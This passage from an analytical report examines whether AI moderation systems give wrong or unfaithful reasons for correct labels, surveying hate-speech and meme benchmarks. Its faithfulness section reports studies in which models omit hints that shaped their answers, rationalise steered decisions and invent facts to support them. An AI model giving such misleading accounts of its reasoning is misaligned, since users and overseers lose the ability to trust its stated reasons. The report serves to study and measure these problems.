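The models' records were worst for harmless comments that contain abusive-sounding words. On four sets of comments with such words, the large models produced complete records for an average of 66.4% of the harmful comments but only 35.3% of the harmless ones. Some of those failures must be wrong labels, since a record with a wrong label doesn't count as complete. A platform normally gives reasons only when it acts against a post, so users don't normally see mistakes about harmless comments that stay up. If the same difference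 holds across the benchmark, the hidden-error rate for removals alone would be lower than 43%.

### False facts about pictures

An explanation of a meme can go wrong earlier, because the system may misdescribe the picture. In November 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, tested this with four collections of memes, about COVID-19, US politics, women and LGBTQ+ Pride. They compared a simple instruction to describe the meme, explain and then decide with more elaborate methods, and checked each rationale in three steps:

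1. A language model separates sentences that describe the picture from sentences that interpret it.
2. The language model splits the descriptions into single facts, such as "a man is holding a bottle".
3. A second model, which can see the picture, confirms or rejects each fact.

The grounding score is the share of facts confirmed in each rationale, averaged over all the memes. A separate attribution score measures whether the rationale identifies the right kind of harm. In many of the comparisons, a more elaborate method improved accuracy while one or both of the other scores fell. Here are three of them, with the simple instruction's result first and the elaborate method's second:

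| Model, memes and method | Accuracy | Grounding | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, COVID-19, U-CoT+ | 60.5 → 72.6 | 69.1 → 59.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, women, MIND | 69.3 → 76.0 | 80.6 → 69.3 | 89.4 → 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pride, Thyme | 60.2 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 77.5 | 72.7 → 65.3 |

U-CoT+ turns the meme into a written description and then reasons about the description. MIND looks up similar memes, derives rules from them and has two copies of the model debate the answer. Thyme is a trained model that can crop and enlarge parts of the picture.

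The grounding score covers rationales for both right and wrong labels, so a fall in it doesn't by itself show more hidden errors. But the earlier bounds imply a minimum number of hidden errors. After U-CoT+ in the first row, at most 59.1% of the rationales were fully confirmed, so at least 40.9% contained a rejected fact. Only 27.4% of the labels were wrong. At least 13.5% of the memes therefore had a correct label and a rationale with a rejected fact, which is at least 19% of the correct labels.

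Not every rejected fact matters. One rationale described a three-panel meme as having four panels, which is no worse than giving the wrong time in a removal notice. The checking model will also have made mistakes.

However, a rationale can depend entirely on one false fact. One of the COVID-19 memes had a caption joking about suicide and another asking whether the pictured object was a vaccine. Thyme misidentified a spray bottle as hand sanitiser, and its rationale was that the meme was harmful because it presented hand sanitiser as a vaccine. The label was right, but the harm was in the joke about suicide. The rationale still had a grounding score of 0.867 out of 1, because the score gives every fact equal weight.

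Wang and colleagues then trained a model with rewards for confirmed facts, including an extra reward when using image tools made the description more accurate. On the political memes, grounding rose from 76.4 to 97.0 and label accuracy from 56.9 to 65.3, so descriptions and labels can evidently improve together. But the training used the same kind of automatic check as the test, and the new rationales were shorter, so they contained less that could be wrong. The attribution score, which measures how well the model identifies what is harmful about a meme, rose only from 76.6 to 76.8 on the same memes.

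### The right label for the wrong kind of harm

The attribution score combines three failures:

Attribution score = 1 − (over-flagging + under-flagging + mis-attribution) ÷ 3

Over-flagging means calling a harmless meme harmful and inventing a harm. Under-flagging means calling a harmful meme harmless and explaining the harm away. An ordinary accuracy test would catch both, because the label is wrong. Mis-attribution means correctly calling a meme harmful but naming the wrong target, type of harm or stance. It is the only hidden error of the three, because the label is right.

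The combined attribution score can fall even when mis-attribution becomes less common. When Qwen3.5-27B used U-CoT+ on the COVID-19 memes, mis-attribution fell from 20.5% to 11.5%, but over-flagging rose from 18.2% to 40.0%, which lowered the score from 84.7 to 79.4.

The following table gives the mis-attribution rates alone, in per cent, for three models with the simple instruction.

| Memes about | Reference answer | Qwen3-8B-VL | Qwen3-32B-VL | Qwen3.5-27B |
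|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Type of target | 14.3 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| US politics | Type of target | 27.1 | 19.6 | 35.6 |
| Women | Type of misogyny | 16.1 | 8.5 | 18.3 |
| LGBTQ+ Pride | Stance | 45.1 | 33.0 | 40.9 |

The larger Qwen3 model did better than the smaller one on three of the four collections. More accurate labels didn't reliably mean better attributions. U-CoT+ raised Qwen3-32B-VL's accuracy on political memes from 58.3% to 64.2%, but it also raised the mis-attribution rate from 19.6% to 37.0%. On the COVID-19 memes, it raised the model's accuracy from 65.0% to 71.5% and cut mis-attribution from 21.6% to 7.5%.

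These rates leave out many hidden errors because Wang and colleagues calculated them only for rationales with no rejected visual facts. That filter may also have left few memes in some groups, so no single rate deserves much weight.

Other features of the test probably inflate the rates. A language model read each rationale and had to choose exactly one answer, although a misogynistic meme can belong to several of the reference types. The instructions were to identify whom the meme targets, but the reference answer for the Pride memes is a stance, so the high rates in the last row are the least reliable. Accuracy with the simple instruction was only between about 57% and 74%, which is too low to trust any of these models to remove memes unsupervised.

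### Equal labels, unequal explanations

The opening example of two systems with the same labels and different reasons has a close counterpart in real data. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, rated explanations of hate-speech labels from 0 to 1 by averaging four checks:

- whether the explanation states a conclusion
- whether hiding the words it quotes changes the model's confidence
- whether it names a protected group
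- whether the quotation and the group fit the decision.

Given two worked examples in the prompt, Google's Gemma-2b model had an accuracy of 87.0% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases, and the larger Gemma-9b had 87.3%. Both had an F1 of 0.913, but Gemma-2b's explanation score was 0.577 and Gemma-9b's was 0.865. Gemma-2b named a protected group in 95% of its explanations, but hiding the words it quoted made little difference to its confidence.

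The score averages over right and wrong labels, so it isn't a hidden-error rate. Under the published formulas, an explanation for a "non-hateful" decision can't score above 0.75. The check for a protected group accepts any group that the explanation connects with hatred. Suppose a classifier reacted to the slur in the football post and explained that the supporter had racially abused the goalkeeper. The accusation would be false, but the explanation could get full marks because it quoted words that mattered to the classifier's decision and named a protected group.

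*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives plainer examples from 500 memes and four older models. GPT-4o mini correctly labelled a racist meme about Black children as hateful, but its explanation cited a harmless stock phrase and ignored the words "shooting range", which made the meme hateful. LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme but cited a phrase that isn't in it. The researchers didn't count how many correct labels had wrong explanations, and they mainly reviewed memes that the models had mislabelled, so their examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

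### When the reference answers are doubtful

Researchers have tried to test reasons alongside labels since at least 2021, when Mathew and colleagues published HateXplain. Their annotators labelled 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choices. Researchers could then score a system on whether it picked out the same words.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) compares those early systems with later ones. The most accurate of the 2021 systems labelled 69.8% of posts correctly but scored only 0.120 for matching the words the annotators marked, where a match requires an overlap of more than half. An older type of network was less accurate, at 62.9%, but scored 0.222 for matching.

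Eilertsen and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model, to give more weight to the words that annotators had highlighted. The strongest version of this training raised the matching score thirtyfold, from 0.019 to 0.572, but raised accuracy only from 68.4% to 70.0%. The matching score does not measure whether these weights show what produced a label.

HateXplain's labels are in doubt. Eilertsen and colleagues' model disagreed with the reference label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those disagreements and judged the reference label problematic in 335 cases, or 17% of the whole test set. Excluding those posts necessarily raised the model's accuracy, from 69.6% to 81.4%, because the model had been marked wrong on all of them. The researchers did not review the 1,325 posts on which the model and the reference agreed, so they could not find cases where both were wrong.

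A second review supports the same conclusion but is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, looked up other posts by the same users and applied the United Nations definition of hate speech. They changed 37 of 76 labels, or 48.7%. But they had chosen posts on which the original annotators disagreed, and only 76 of the 350 such posts in the test set were still online. The three reviewers agreed only modestly with one another before they discussed the difficult cases (alpha 0.52).

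Doubtful reference labels make it harder to count how often a model reaches the correct label for the wrong reasons. A model's label may count as correct only because it repeats the annotators' mistake. If the model has a good reason to contradict a bad reference label, its answer still counts as wrong.

Explanations may help find such cases. When a model and the reference label disagreed, Hu and Lee's annotators preferred the model's answer 74.8% of the time if its explanation had scored above 0.5, and the reference label 77.3% of the time if the explanation had scored lower. However, the annotators could see the model's explanation, and a well-written one may have persuaded them even when it was wrong.

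### The range that the evidence supports

When capable models moderate text, estimates of the share of correct labels that rest on wrong reasons range from about one in ten to about one in two. Most of the difference comes from what counts as an error. If only a wrong category counts, the rate is 10% to 15% of the comments that models correctly labeled harmful. If any mismatch in the record counts, it is 38% to 51% of all correct labels. Reddit's audit is at the low end, where about 9% of matching labels in its contested sample were "indefensible". For memes, mis-attribution ranged from 8.5% to 45.1% with the simple instruction, but those models were too inaccurate to be good evidence about a system that a platform might trust.

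The lower text figures are closer to what should worry a user, because they involve something like the wrong rule and don't depend on how an annotator phrased the target. Even so, one wrong reason in ten would be a lot. In the earlier example, a platform removed 12 million posts a day, and a quarter of those removals were correct. If one in ten of the correct removals came with a wrong reason, 300,000 users a day would receive a wrong explanation.

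An average of these figures would have no clear meaning. The studies use different denominators: all correct labels, correct "harmful" labels, or only those whose rationales had passed a visual check. They also count different failures. A record can have the wrong category but the right target, and a decision can be indefensible under a community's rules even if every stated fact is true. People set the reference records for the Chinese comments, whereas language models judged the meme rationales and the Reddit decisions. Most of the test sets contain a far higher share of violations than a platform's ordinary traffic.

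None of these studies examined notices that a platform actually sent. A direct estimate would need a random sample of correct removals with their notices, and several people to judge whether each notice stated true facts and cited a rule that applied, and whether any mistake was important. If the true rate is near 10%, a sample of about 900 removals would estimate it to within two percentage points.

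## Whether flawed reasons reveal faults in the system

If one correct removal in ten comes with a wrong reason, a platform could treat those reasons as clumsy wording or as a sign that its system may be faulty.

The football post shows how a bad reason for a correct decision could be a sign of other mistakes. In one version of the example, the classifier reacted to the slur and almost ignored the remark about refugees. The same classifier would probably remove a post by a supporter who quotes the slur only to condemn it, and leave up a post that calls refugees vermin without using a slur. A platform that investigated the faulty reason for this correct removal could find both kinds of mistake before its users did.

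But suppose a language model removes the post because of the vermin remark, and a separate program then writes the notice and cites the slur because it is the most conspicuous word. The supporter receives the same false notice, but this time there is nothing wrong with the labels. Retraining the model would not fix the problem, because the fault is in the program that writes the notice.

Elbakian and Carton separate two questions that people in this dispute tend to confuse. They use "internal faithfulness" for whether an explanation shows the logic that produced the label, and "external faithfulness" for whether a mistake in the explanation is a sign of a mistake in the label. A rash can be a reliable sign of an infection without having caused the fever. Similarly, a flawed reason might be a useful sign of a wrong label even if the reason played no part in the decision.

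### Testing whether a reason is faithful

If stated reasons were always faithful, a wrong reason would show that the system had used a wrong basis, and the dispute would be over. Nobody can observe a model's real reasons, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly by changing the input, tampering with the written reasoning or measuring the model's internal activity.

Turpin and colleagues used the first method in 2023 and found, according to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), that language models often changed their answers because of something irrelevant, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The models then wrote logical-sounding reasoning that left out the real cause. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a later version of the test. Researchers add a hint about the answer to the question, select the cases where the model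 used the hint, and check whether its reasoning mentions it. According to a forum summary of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. To test a moderation system this way, an engineer could add the line "three users have reported this post" and check whether the label changes and whether the stated reason mentions the reports.

Reasoning models write out their working before giving a shorter answer, and a platform might show its users only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that open-weight models acknowledged a hint that influenced them in their working in 87.8% of cases, but in their answer in only 32.8%. A platform that keeps the working may therefore have much better evidence about its system than its users receive.

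However, an explanation that leaves out a hint may still have contributed to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes reasoning that has failed the hint test, replaces all of it with three dots, and counts it as faithful, though incomplete, if the answer then changes. Researchers also disagree about whether newer models use the hints. Anthropic has written that they no longer do, which would leave the test with nothing to measure, but *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this.

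In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's written reasoning to see whether its answers changed. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing about four sentences of reasoning each time. The researchers then cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut or corrupted, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could answer without it.

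Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning can be faithful even if the model generates it after reaching an answer. A judge who sees at once that a contract is void can still record the actual grounds afterwards.

The third method examines a model's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from this activity, and compared it with a second model that could read only the reasoning written so far. On the easier, general-knowledge questions, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, long before it was evident from the text. On the harder, graduate-level science questions, the two improved at much the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was smaller for OpenAI's GPT-OSS,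 with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

The cases judged by Na's guardrails resemble the easy questions, since a probe could detect the verdicts early in the reasoning. Most moderation cases probably do too, because a competent model can recognise the remark about vermin without step-by-step reasoning. For such posts, we should expect the label to be the same whatever the model writes.

Probes can mislead, though, because they may detect the next word and not a decision. Just before a model writes a word, its internal state must contain whatever it needs to write that word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a probe was no better than chance at reading the final answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but its accuracy was 0.857 one token before. A different model on a different task gave the opposite result, with the final answer dominating.

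Researchers get stronger evidence when they alter a model's internal state and observe the effect. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes detect a model's decision to use an external tool before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the internal activity towards the opposite decision reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the model's reasoning often rationalised the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applied a similar method to question answering. Models pushed towards wrong answers sometimes invented facts to support them, sometimes gave true facts that didn't support them, and quite often did both.

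This suggests that a moderation notice could contain a false fact because the model chose the label first and then invented a detail of the post to justify it. But the experiment forced the models into wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often they invent support for right ones.

These methods can disagree. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests that delete words from the input and check whether the label changes, because a language model may give a different label and explanation the second time even if the input stays the same. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) repeats the criticism that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and adds that human explanations of toxicity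 can't be treated as a gold standard either.

### Predicting the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. This turns Schauer's point that a reason commits its author on other cases into a measurement. A model decides a case and explains its decision. An observer, in practice another language model, predicts how the first model will decide a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

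Gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the observer predicts 80% of the decisions correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%, which means the observer makes 30% fewer mistakes with the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases involving patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when the other models were stronger, so they seem to contain some information that other models lack.

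Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, saying it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

If moderation explanations behave the same way, they are worth reading for clues about how a system will treat other posts, but nobody should rely on any single one. The cases studied, though, were mostly short profiles with a handful of features, far simpler than a social-media post.

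### Whether bad reasons and wrong labels go together

Suppose stated reasons are often unfaithful. They could still be a useful warning if they go wrong more often when the label does.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest count of unfaithful reasoning, although its questions concern logic, mathematics, biology and general facts rather than moderation. Two experts read more than a thousand pieces of reasoning by four models and marked a piece as unfaithful if it seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen, or if its steps didn't lead to the answer.

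| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The answer was wrong in 24% of the cases with faithful reasoning and 52% of those with unfaithful reasoning. So unfaithful reasoning was a warning sign of a wrong answer in this collection, where a third of all the answers were wrong.

Unfaithful reasoning would be a much weaker warning of a wrong label in a more accurate system. Suppose 97% of a system's labels are right, and its reasoning is unfaithful for 23% of the right labels and 52% of the wrong ones. About 6% of the decisions with unfaithful reasoning would then have a wrong label, compared with 3% of all decisions. The risk would be about double, but most of these labels would still be right, so unfaithful reasoning alone would be a poor reason to reverse a particular decision.

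Even the doubling may overstate the link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. The experts couldn't see inside the models, so they judged faithfulness from the text, and recognising an answer as wrong may have made them more suspicious of its reasoning. Difficulty could also cause both wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning. On logic questions, the share of unfaithful reasoning rose from 18% for easy ones to 38% for hard ones. On biology questions, it rose from 20% to 74% when the material was unlike the model's training data. This second increase suggests that worsening reasons might help platforms identify unfamiliar posts, such as those containing the new slang and insults that users constantly produce.

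Comparing models by accuracy would not have revealed which reasoned more faithfully. On algebra, Qwen2.5-7B answered 88.6% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 75.3%, but Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful slightly more often (26% against 22%). Automated checks are also unreliable. Shen and colleagues tried eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. The best was to ask a language model to judge the whole explanation, which had F1 scores between 42 and 79 out of 100. This method generally did worse on the two more advanced models.

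Elbakian and Carton's study is closer to moderation, because one of its five tasks was to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 quote the passages that supported each label, then compared the quotations with passages people had marked. The table gives the average F1 of the quotations for right and wrong labels.

| Task | GPT-4, right label | GPT-4, wrong label | Gemini, right label | Gemini, wrong label |
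|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Medical treatments | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Health claims | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On four of the five tasks, GPT-4's quotations were significantly worse when its label was wrong. For Gemini, the link between wrong labels and worse quotations was strong on the first two tasks and practically absent on the other three.

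The scoring method may explain some of the link between bad reasons and wrong labels for personal attacks, so the result may be weaker support than it looks for treating bad reasons as a warning. When GPT-4's label was wrong, it still quoted nearly all of the passages that people had marked (recall of 0.92, against 0.94 when the label was right), but it also quoted a great deal that nobody had marked, so precision fell from 0.85 to 0.18. People had marked passages only in comments that they considered attacks. If GPT-4 wrongly called a harmless comment an attack and quoted a phrase from it, the phrase could not match anything, so one mistake counted against both the label and the evidence. The published averages don't separate these false alarms from missed attacks, so the strength of the link is uncertain.

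A wrong label can also come with a sound reason. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) examined models trained to explain their judgements of persuasive images. Between 74% and 81% of their wrong predictions came with a rationale that matched the picture and supported the decision. If moderation models behave like this, a platform that audited only posts with bad reasons would miss most of its wrong labels.

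### The same sentence about seven groups

Those studies compare a reason with the label on the same item. A flawed reason would be more useful as a warning about other items, particularly ones that a platform's usual accuracy test leaves out or doesn't examine separately.

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (September 2026), Wang and Song looked for such a fault. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, and filled each with the name of each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Nothing else in the sentence changed. Four language models labelled each sentence and gave a reason.

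All four models did very well on the full HateCheck test by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hateful items and the share of harmless items that a model labels correctly. To check whether the models treated the groups alike, Wang and Song took the share of hateful sentences about one group that a model missed and subtracted the average share it missed for the other six groups on the same templates.

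| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates on which the label depended on the group | Excess misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | No clear gap |

Hy4 missed about one in ten of the hateful sentences about women, but only about one in a hundred of the same sentences about the other groups. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but was the most consistent. A platform that chose a model by balanced accuracy would have picked DeepSeek and missed more hate against women.

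The models' reasons changed along with their labels. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand trans people like you" hate speech, citing aversion to trans people as a group. When the sentence was about women, its explanation cited personal dislike of a specific individual. GLM treated a threat to murder "that trans person" as hateful and the same threat against "that woman" as exaggerated frustration.

When DeepSeek, GLM and Hy4 missed a hateful sentence about women, between 56% and 73% of their reasons described it as personal or as not targeting a group. When they correctly labelled the same sentences about other groups, at most 7% of their reasons did so. In 22 of the 30 sentence templates that Hy4 missed for women, and 9 of the 16 that DeepSeek missed, the model gave a personalised reason for the sentence about women but mentioned protected status for at least one other group.

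Wang and Song tested whether the models missed hate against women because they didn't know it counts as hate speech. They gave the models HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant, and GLM's hardly moved. DeepSeek now wrote that the threat to murder "that woman" didn't target her as a member of a protected group.

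The definition was added to fix one fault, but it made another worse. It doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught. Its explanation was that immigrants weren't on the list. Its excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

A careful reader might reasonably treat the two threats differently, even though only the name of the group has changed, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the person's identity. But this can't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which attacks women in general. The evidence is also limited because the sentences are artificial, all four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song ran them on only two days in September.

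### Why an unfaithful reason can still be evidence

Wang and Song treat a reason as the criterion stated in a model's output, and compare the criteria stated for matching sentences. They don't claim that these reasons describe how the models produced their labels.

This comparison works even if every reason is unfaithful. Suppose a referee sends off one player for a tackle, calling it reckless, but lets another stay on after an identical tackle, calling that one only clumsy. Even if the referee invented both explanations, they cannot both come from one standard applied to every player, and anyone investigating further would know to examine how the referee treats the two teams.

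A model that has labelled a sentence "not hateful" has to write an explanation that fits the label, so it can hardly write that the sentence attacks a protected group. Part of the contrast therefore follows from the labels themselves, whatever happened inside the model. The specific reason the model gives is more informative. Hy4 tended to call hate against women personal, but it called some hostility to immigrants political commentary. Those are different mistakes, and a platform would need different examples to test for each.

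Someone who cares only about outcomes can fairly point out that the labels revealed the gap. Wang and Song counted wrong labels to find that Hy4 missed more hate against women, and they could have done so if the models had never given a reason. The reasons helped describe the fault and suggested a remedy, but the remedy didn't work. The revealing reasons also came with missed hate speech, so the errors were already visible in the labels.

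Reasons would help more where a platform has not yet thought of the right test. There are many ways to group posts, and a platform that noticed "personal dislike" recurring in decisions about women would know to try this one. In another example, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its reasons described the words as a quotation but still counted them against the author. Those reasons contain no false fact about the post, but they show that the model is applying a rule without the exception for slurs quoted to condemn them.

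The models' confidence would have been a poor guide to their errors. MiniMax gave 84% of its wrong labels a confidence of at least 0.9. Across the models, confidence in wrong labels was about the same for every group, so sending only the uncertain decisions to human moderators would not have closed the gap for women.

### Systems that react to particular words

Even when a classifier writes no explanation, researchers can detect a bad basis for its labels by estimating how much each word contributed to its score. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: An Explainability-Driven Analysis of Harmful Content Detection*, did this with a classifier trained on 20,000 comments from news websites. It labelled 94% of another 4,000 comments correctly, but labelling every comment harmless would have been correct 92% of the time. Its F1 score for toxic comments was 0.62.

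Dhara and Sheth used Shapley Additive Explanations, which estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's score. When the classifier correctly identified a toxic comment, most of the score came from a few explicit insults or emotional words. When it wrongly flagged a harmless comment, the cause was often a single swear word or political term. The toxic comments it missed tended to be indirectly abusive, without such words.

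The football example would lead us to expect this pattern. Relying on explicit words produces correct labels when abuse is explicit, false alarms when a harmless comment contains a strong word, and misses when abuse is polite. The weaker results on harmless comments with abusive-sounding words in *VARM-Bench* may have a similar cause. However, Dhara and Sheth support the pattern with selected examples and don't count how often it occurs. They also tried another method, Integrated Gradients, which spread the credit over many more words. How strongly the classifier seems to rely on explicit words therefore depends partly on the method used to measure it.

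The reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang studied are a severe test of the same weakness, since every post contains a slur and only the context shows whether it is affectionate or hostile. The systems did badly. Their overall agreement with the annotators was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system could have been right 59% of the time by always giving that answer. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only when the prompt included definitions. (The annotators had been told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question. The basic prompt didn't tell the models this, which may account for some of the disagreement.)

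The explanations were little help in deciding which labels to believe. Five of the systems wrote explanations, and these were very similar across systems even where the labels differed. Their average similarity was 0.915 on a scale where 1 means identical, although this measure tends to be high for any two texts on the same subject.

When the models explained reclaimed uses of the n-word, they used general terms such as "communities" and "empowerment" and seldom mentioned Black people unless the prompt encouraged it. The n-word was also the slur on which nearly every system agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. This is a faint clue that vague reasons accompany bad labels, but with only three slurs to compare, the overlap could easily be luck.

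These systems were clearly unreliable even without reading their explanations, so Chance and Chang's results provide little evidence about hidden errors, which matter most when the labels look good. The results do show that a better score can be misleading. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it became more lenient towards every post, including the hostile ones.

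### A test that would settle the dispute

None of these studies measured whether a system that gives bad reasons for correct labels on one set of posts goes on to make more wrong labels on another. That is the main point in dispute, and researchers could test it directly:

1. Choose about 30 moderation systems and run them on a sample of posts from one platform. Have people check the labels and the reasons, and calculate each system's hidden-error rate.
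2. Run the same systems on posts from a different source and count only the wrong labels.
3. Among systems that were about equally accurate on the first set, check whether those with more hidden errors made more wrong labels on the second.

Suppose two systems each label 97% of one test set correctly, but one gives bad reasons for 10% of its correct labels and the other for 40%. If their accuracy on a second set falls to 90% and 80% respectively, and other pairs of systems behave similarly, then bad reasons are a warning sign that the first accuracy score didn't show. If both fall to 85%, and bad reasons make no difference across the other pairs either, a platform can treat them as a problem with its notices and leave the classifier alone.

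The systems compared need to be equally accurate, because a more capable model may give better labels and better reasons everywhere. The comparison also needs enough systems. With only six, as in the main *VARM-Bench* comparison, even a rank correlation of 0.8 could plausibly be due to chance, but with 30, chance would be an unlikely explanation for a correlation of about 0.4.

The second set of posts also has to differ from the first in a way that researchers understand. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing a model on another dataset without measuring how the two differ. It supplies eight tests of about 1,000 posts each, including posts that attack groups absent from the training data. It also found that models trained on structured annotations, which break hate speech into its parts, could still rely on accidental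 patterns in their training data. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) found that the ability to recognise general hate speech carried over only partly to misogyny, so the second set could also concentrate on a single kind of hate. If researchers suspect that a classifier reacts to slurs, the second set should contain many posts that quote slurs to condemn them and many dehumanising remarks without slurs.

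Eilertsen and colleagues' training made their model match the annotators' highlighted words far better, but its labels on the same dataset hardly improved. If the earlier version had been relying on accidental patterns in that dataset, the benefit of the training would show up mainly on posts from other sources. Researchers could test whether better reasons improve the labels by comparing both versions' labels on such posts.

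## Whether explanations make enforcement more acceptable to users

Platforms write removal notices for users more than for engineers. If users who receive an explanation accept a removal more readily and break fewer rules afterwards, a platform gains from giving one, whether or not it describes how the classifier reached its decision. But the football supporter might accept a false reason as readily as a true one, in which case their acceptance would be little evidence that the platform deserves it.

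### Tyler's research on fair treatment

The expectation that explanations help comes largely from research on how people respond to the state. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology, found that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) lists four sources of perceived legitimacy in Tyler's framework: fair procedure, good decision-making, good treatment and trust in the authority's motives. People who regard an authority as legitimate are more likely to comply and cooperate with it.

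For moderation, this predicts that a supporter who disagrees with a removal may still accept it, and follow the hate rule next time, if the platform seems neutral and respectful. A good explanation could help with all four sources, because it suggests that somebody read the post, applied a rule and had a proper motive. *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) cites later work by Tyler and others in which social-media users who thought moderation was fairer broke fewer rules afterwards.

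Tyler also observed that, for the largest group of people, legitimacy means getting the outcome they wanted. If that holds for moderation, no notice will do much to satisfy a user who thinks the post should have stayed up.

### How much agreement with the decision matters

Pan and colleagues tested this on 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four real posts that might count as incitement, hate speech or misinformation. The researchers had picked posts that divided people in an earlier survey. They told participants, at random, that Facebook had taken each post down or left it up. They attributed each decision to a different decision-maker: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. Participants then answered five questions about the decision-maker, such as whether they trusted it and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers added up to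 a legitimacy score with a 20-point range.

Participants scored the expert panel 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 higher than the jury, and the other differences were too small to be reliable. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who made it. Those who most strongly agreed gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who most strongly disagreed. One step up the five-point agreement scale was associated with about the same increase as replacing the algorithm with experts. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores.

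This favours the outcome view, though less strongly than it first appears. One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision-maker had handled the post, which is nearly the same as asking whether they agreed with the decision, although the other questions gave similar results. The experiment also hardly tested Tyler's claim about treatment, because it varied only a short description of who had decided. Participants received no reason beyond the category of violation, and none had lost a post of their own. Because the decisions were random, participants also had many to disagree with. An accurate platform would make fewer decisions that most people dislike, so agreement might explain less there.

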